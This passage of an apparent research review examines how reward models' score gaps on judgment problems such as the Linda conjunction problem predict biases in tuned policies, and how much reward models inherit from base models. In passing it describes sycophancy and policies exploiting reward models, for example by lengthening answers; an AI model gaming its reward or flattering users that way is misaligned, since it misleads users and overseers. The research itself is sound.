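They then split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and used best-of-n sampling on answers from a different policy. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Gaps measured on one model's instructed replies therefore predicted what the reward model would select from another model's ordinary replies.

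That is encouraging, but the same reward model both supplied the prediction and chose the answers, and no policy was trained. The evidence about training is weaker. A publicly released policy tuned with PPO agreed with users more than the model it started from, but the study reports this comparison only for all prompts together, so it doesn't show that the gaps predicted which prompts would change. The gaps don't obviously explain the overall rise either, since correcting the user scored higher on most prompts.

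Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt where the user is wrong:

$$c = \max\left(0,\ \lambda\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right)$$

In the case where the original policy gives the biased answer 40% of the time, the gap is 1 and the penalty is 0.5, $c$ is exactly 1. The correction cancels the gap, so the policy still gives the biased answer 40% of the time. The researchers prove that, of the policies that agree no more often than the original, this one is closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced. Using a single value of $c$ for all such prompts would be more practical and would keep the average rate of agreement from rising.

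They did not test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar deduction from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction depends on a program that can reliably detect agreement, and a policy tuned against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults. It also leaves the original bias in place, so a policy that commits the conjunction fallacy 40% of the time before tuning would still do so afterwards.

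In a decoy problem, choosing the target is not a mistake, so penalising it in both versions would be wrong. By the same mathematics, subtracting $D$ from the target's score only in the treatment version would keep the decoy effect in the policy's log odds at its original size.

### Why hand-written answers can mislead

The six replies to the Linda problem can show what a reward model favours, but a policy may never write similar replies. Suppose it produces a textbook-style reply with the wrong conclusion once in 10,000 attempts, and that reply scores 1 point above all the others. Tuning with a penalty of 0.5 raises its frequency to only about 7 in 10,000, so the reward model's error barely affects the policy.

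Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if two sets of scores differ only on answers the policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, tuning the policy on either set for a limited time produces almost the same result. This holds even if training takes every possible answer into account, so it doesn't depend on rare answers being missed in sampling.

Common answers, by contrast, can gain too much. In the simplified policies that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's current average. Suppose a correct explanation scores 1 and makes up 1% of replies, a plain biased reply scores 0.8 and makes up 40%, and the remaining replies score −1. The average is −0.26, so the push is $0.40 \times 1.06$, or 0.42, on the biased reply and $0.01 \times 1.26$, or 0.013, on the correct one.

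The biased reply's probability therefore rises more than 30 times as fast as the correct explanation's at first, despite its lower score. If the penalty is weak enough, the formula predicts that the correct explanation will eventually become the more likely reply, but Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck on the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A developer who stopped training early would see the bias grow even though the reward model favoured the correct answer.

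Hand-written replies also differ from the policy's own in quality. A researcher who writes right and wrong replies matched for length and tone might find that the correct conclusion adds 0.4 to the score. But if the policy usually hedges when it is right and sounds certain when it is wrong, its wrong replies could score 0.5 higher on average than its right ones, because newer reward models penalise hedging. Tuning would then push the policy towards the error.

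Both measurements are correct, but predicting how tuning will change the policy requires scoring the policy's own replies, with their differences in style intact, because tuning optimizes the whole score.

A researcher can make that prediction before any tuning takes place. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates a tuned policy by sampling 8,192 answers to each prompt from the original policy and weighting each one by the exponential of its score. For a bias problem, the predicted rate is the total weight of the biased answers divided by the total weight of all the answers:

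$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{biased}} e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{i} e^{r_i/\lambda}}$$

If the penalty is very weak, a few top-scoring answers supply nearly all the weight, and the estimate becomes unreliable even with thousands of samples.

### How well reward-model tests predict tuned models

No study has checked such predictions for classic judgment problems, but several have tested whether a reward model's score on a general benchmark predicts how good the tuned policy will be. The answer depends on how developers use the reward model.

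Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling well. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other evaluations. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on those evaluations.

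Scores on the same benchmark predicted the results of tuning much less well. Malik and colleagues tuned the same policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similar ones. Some of the top scorers hardly helped, because they were built from a different model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts than the tuning used. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of tuning.

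A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six reward models, including one built for the study to rank every pair correctly while giving all the answers similar scores. A seventh reward model, rather than people, judged the policies.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's improvement after one pass through the training prompts |
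|---|---|
| Spread of scores over the policy's own answers | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of spread and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from six reward models, so the one that was accurate by design but trained policies slowly has a large influence on them, and they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship varies with the models compared. They argue more broadly that a tiny reward gap in the right direction has little effect. When they tuned several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy.

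Shang and colleagues ran the largest of these tuning comparisons, with 13 reward models, four policies and three runs of each combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring mistakes that involved only answers scoring below the policy's average usually raised the correlation, but it remained weak. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not consistently raise it, so rare answers were probably not the main reason that accuracy predicted improvement poorly in that experiment.

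Other recent results are similar. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences with the models' performance in use. Even for the best benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, so best-of-n results can be hard to predict too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better chat performance, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A policy tuned against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much steadier for a policy tuned against a 72-billion-parameter model.

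Checking a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict the quality of the tuned model. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write a rationale before judging. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the tuned models. On one benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95 when the score also required a sound rationale. Ordinary reward models write no rationale, but the finding supports keeping the bad-reason reply in the Linda test.

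Reward gaps may still predict a bias. The benchmark studies test whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy by some independent standard. Predicting a bias only requires the policy to move towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are mistaken, and policies usually do. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the spread of scores correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward that each policy was tuned on.

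The greater uncertainty is about transfer. The formula applies to prompts that the policy is trained on, so any change on conjunction or decoy problems may have to transfer from training on requests for recipes, summaries and code.

### What a decisive study would measure

In a convincing test, the researchers would publish their predictions before tuning began. For each item, they would sample several hundred answers from the untuned policy, sort them by conclusion and manner, and score them with every reward model. They would then calculate the predicted rates from the weighted samples. They could also score the six-reply set to find out whether hand-written answers predict the change as accurately as the policy's own.

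Results from a single reward model could match the predictions by luck. Testing eight reward models with two starting policies and three random seeds would take 48 tuning runs, which is feasible with small models. For each policy, some of the reward models should be built from the same base model as the policy, since tuning often fails otherwise. A few extra runs with the scores shuffled among the answers would show how much the biases change for reasons unrelated to which answers the reward model scores highly.

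The researchers would repeat the runs with two sets of training prompts, one with only ordinary requests and one that also includes bias problems. They would test both sets of runs on items with new content and a new structure, unlike the experiment with three biased labels for every correct one.

The main result would be the correlation, across biases, between the predicted and observed changes in log odds. Estimating it precisely requires many biases. With 30, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. With only four problem types (decoys, framing, conjunctions and syllogisms), the interval would be about −0.89 to 0.99, too wide to show whether the predicted and observed changes are correlated, however many items each type had.

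A correlation across biases could also arise without any influence from the reward models. Some biases may be easier to change, and every reward model might happen to favour changing them. Researchers should therefore check, for each bias separately, whether the policies tuned against reward models with larger gaps changed more.

They would also need separate samples for the prediction and the starting rate. If one sample happened to contain unusually few biased answers, using it for both would lower the predicted rate and exaggerate the later increase, distorting the correlation.

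Several checkpoints from each run would help explain a failed prediction. If a bias grew early and then shrank, the policy may have learned a common, mediocre answer before a better one. If the predictions held for policies tuned on bias problems but not for those tuned on ordinary requests, the reward gaps would reliably predict what tuning teaches directly, but would be a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot's biases change.

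## How much a reward model takes from its base model

A reward model that favours the conjunction fallacy may have got that preference from its base model rather than from the people who labelled its training data. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then training the result on labelled comparisons. The rest of the network starts with what the language model learned from its own training text, which probably included many discussions of the Linda problem.

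Labels probably shape some of a reward model's preferences, such as the one for structure and jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in training data. But on a problem unlike any in that data, the model's scores depend heavily on what it took from its base model.

### "Freedom" and "love"

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) re-examined the ten reward models from the one-word token study. Six are built on Meta's Llama 3 language models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They had the models score words from a published psychological list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") from communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). They compared the words by rank instead of raw score.

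When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing, so the models don't just score certain words higher regardless of the question. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

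A second list, of moral words, gave less consistent results. When the question changed from asking for the best to asking for the worst, the difference between the families reversed for words about care, as expected, but kept the same direction for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. The lack of reversal looks more like a preference for the words themselves.

Released models also differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore took 82 of the nouns and calculated how likely small Gemma and Llama language models were to reply with each one. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model from them.

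They also ran the tuning formula from the previous section backwards. If tuning turns probabilities $\pi_0$ into $\pi$, the reward must have been

$$r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios, so the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. They compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models on the "greatest thing ever" question. "Freedom" scored above "love" in the Gemma-to-Llama direction every time.

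### The same comparisons on different base models

To isolate the base model's influence, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback collection.

With the Skywork data, the difference between the two reward models was largest early in training, narrowed over the first few checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With Unified Feedback, the difference shrank with more comparisons, and the researchers estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 or more to overcome it. A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned even further towards communion, and 106,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the others.

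Two reward models from another team still differed after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the training deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The controlled runs are good evidence that the base model can matter when the labels are identical, but the size of the effect is less certain. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network frozen. Full training might erase more of the base model's influence. They also fixed the random seed, so the runs don't show how much the difference varies by chance.

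The study concerns values, not judgment problems. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and raters comparing chatbot replies would rarely have a reason to favour one. The Linda problem has a correct answer, so labels that generally reward sound reasoning might more easily correct an error inherited from the base model. Inheritance could even help, because a base model trained on many explanations of the fallacy may pass on the right answer.

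Results from Malik and colleagues suggest that the base model's influence depends on what is being measured. While developing RewardBench 2, they trained reward models from several base models on two sets of comparisons: Skywork, with 80,000, and Tulu, with 270,000 labelled by GPT-4o. The table shows scores out of 100 for two kinds of question. "Several right answers" covers questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

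| Base model and comparisons | Factual accuracy | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, Skywork | 62.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, Tulu | 69.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, Skywork | 60.6 | 56.0 |

On factual accuracy, changing the training comparisons makes an average difference of 10.7 points, and changing the base model makes a difference of 4.1. On questions with several right answers, the differences are 2.2 points for the comparisons and 10.9 for the base model. These figures are a rough guide, because they come from the best of several runs for each combination and the two sets of comparisons differ in prompts and size as well as labels. Still, there is no reason to expect the base model to matter equally for decoys, framing, conjunctions and syllogisms.

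### Cognitive biases after a swap of instruction data

The closest evidence on cognitive biases comes from Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped the instruction data of OLMo and T5. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with CogBias, and tested how well the models' bias scores grouped by pretrained model and by instruction data. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, the result was 0.10 for pretrained model and 0.03 for instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but the groups still overlapped heavily. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral.

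Not all individual biases followed the pretrained model. The table gives scores averaged over three random seeds for the two instruction datasets, Tulu and Flan.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The loss-aversion score depended on the instruction data, while the framing and belief scores hardly changed with it. With 32 biases, a few such patterns could arise by chance, especially since changing the seed alone changed some scores a lot. OLMo's score for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs on the same data.

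The retrained T5 is also an imperfect stand-in for the original Flan-T5. It scored 0.11 on framing, compared with 0.44 for the original. To save computing time, the researchers retrained it with LoRA on only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter training may have preserved more of the pretrained model's behaviour.

The experiment tested only instruction tuning, so its results may not hold for reward-based tuning. A reward can push a policy towards answers that appear in none of the training examples, and the reward model has preferences that come from its own base model.

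### What later training adds

Training after pretraining can also add biases. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B at four stages of training in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, using 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They ran each prompt 30 times and called it biased if more than 65% of the answers were the same.

The share of biased prompts rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after instruction tuning. It reached 46.2% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

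The researchers then placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Biases that persisted through this rewording rose slightly, from 9.8% of prompts after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training, while those that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The more persistent a bias was after instruction tuning, the more often the favoured answer matched the pretrained model's, from 21% of prompts in the least persistent group to 62% in the most persistent.

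Repeating "monarch" is not a heuristics-and-biases error. The comparison between stages is also slightly uneven, because the pretrained model received its questions in a different format and the researchers derived the prompts from OLMo's instruction data. But the method would transfer well to heuristics-and-biases problems. If a reward gap on a conjunction problem keeps its sign across many rewordings, it becomes more plausible that the reward model inherited the gap from its base model, though there are other possible explanations.

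Comparisons can also create a preference that the pretrained model lacks. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task. The message stops just before the result. Pretrained models gave heads and tails roughly equal probability, while most of the tuned models favoured the side that led to the harmless task.

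In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, that preference appeared at the DPO stage, which used comparisons of chat answers. It never appeared in a parallel OLMo model whose DPO stage used comparisons of reasoning quality. Nguyen used only ten tasks of each kind, and the preference is a value rather than a mistake, but the result is evidence against the idea that every preference comes from pretraining.

### Social biases and benchmark rank

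Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, checked whether a reward model with a high benchmark score still has the social biases it inherited. They turned existing datasets into pairs of answers and scored them with 16 reward models and 11 preference-tuned policies. In one dataset, a short context comes with one sentence that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it.

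Twelve of the 16 reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite. Among the 24 models with scores on the original RewardBench, those with higher scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) more, but not those about gender (−0.37, not statistically significant). Among the 13 reward models with benchmark scores, the correlation between benchmark performance and avoiding occupational stereotypes was 0.51, which was also not significant, though a larger sample might reveal a link.

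The correlations for race and religion came largely from differences between base-model families, and disappeared when the researchers compared models within each family. They conclude that family predicts stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank does. This finding is consistent with the base-model explanation but doesn't establish it, because models in one family often share preference data too.

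The study is a reason not to treat a high benchmark rank as evidence that a reward model is free of cognitive biases. It also shows why results should be reported separately for each bias. Skywork Llama 8B chose the answer that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but it did so in 36% of gender pairs and 60% of religion pairs. An average over decoy and conjunction problems could hide a similar split.

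Benchmark rank may still be useful for problems with a correct answer. In the study, accuracy on safety and ethics datasets that label one answer as right had a correlation of 0.80 with the benchmark score, though this fell to 0.48 among the 13 reward models alone. Conjunctions and syllogisms resemble those datasets more than they resemble stereotype pairs. The Linda problem resembles both, because it has a correct answer but its tempting answer relies on a stereotype. A reward model's treatment of stereotypes could therefore affect its gap on that problem regardless of its sensitivity to probability.

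### Separating the labels from the base model

A simple model of the reward gap shows which controls a researcher needs. Write $G$ for the score of the biased answer minus the score of the correct one, and $B$ for the log odds that the base model itself gives to the biased answer over the correct one. Suppose the gap is the sum of a contribution $L$ from the labels and a share $k$ of the base model's own leaning:

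$$G = L + kB$$

If two reward models have the same labels but different base models, $P$ and $Q$, subtracting their gaps removes $L$:

$$G_P - G_Q = k\,(B_P - B_Q)$$

If they have the same base model but different labels, subtracting removes $kB$ and leaves the difference between the labels' contributions. A complete test therefore trains every combination. The numbers here are invented:

| Base model | Its own log odds, $B$ | Gap with labels 1 | Gap with labels 2 |
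|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $Q$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Changing the base model moves the gap by 0.6 with either set of labels. The base models' own log odds differ by 1.5, so $k$ is $0.6/1.5$, or 0.4. With labels 1, $L$ is $0.1 - 0.4$, or −0.3. Those labels favour the correct answer, yet the reward model built on $P$ slightly favours the biased answer. If the 0.6 had differed between the two sets of labels, the base model would also be affecting what the reward model learns from the labels, and the simple sum would not hold.

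$B$ is easiest to measure with short answers. The researcher gives the base model the problem, reads the probabilities of "(a)" and "(b)", and averages the log odds over both orders of the options. Longer replies need to be the same length, because every extra token lowers a reply's probability. For decoy and framing problems, the baseline is the change in $B$ between the two versions.

Most developers start from an instruction-tuned model, so the researcher should take these probabilities from both that model and the pretrained model it was tuned from. The starting model also affects the reward model's quality. Malik and colleagues' best reward model trained from the pretrained Llama 8B averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, while their best one trained from the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8.

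A researcher can vary only the labels by keeping the prompts and answers and changing which answer is labeled as better. Another test is to train the reward model without any comparisons about probability or logic. If the gap on conjunction problems stays the same, those comparisons were not its source.

Each combination needs several random seeds, and the score gaps need a common scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that changing a pronoun's gender moved one reward model's scores by about 27 points on average and another's by 0.002, mainly because the models use different scales. Dividing each gap by the reward model's typical gap on ordinary pairs of answers would make the gaps easier to compare across models.

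Developers often build the policy from the same base model as the reward model, so the base model can affect tuning through both. Suppose a policy built on $P$ starts with the same log odds of 1.0, so it gives the biased answer 73% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, the gap of 0.1 raises that rate to 77%. If the reward model had inherited nothing, its gap would have been −0.3, and the same labels would have lowered the rate to 60%.

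If a reward model and a policy share a base model, the reward model's gaps can therefore match the tuned policy's biases even if tuning changed the policy very little. This is another reason to compare the gaps with the change in the policy's log odds, and to include policies whose base model differs from the reward model's.
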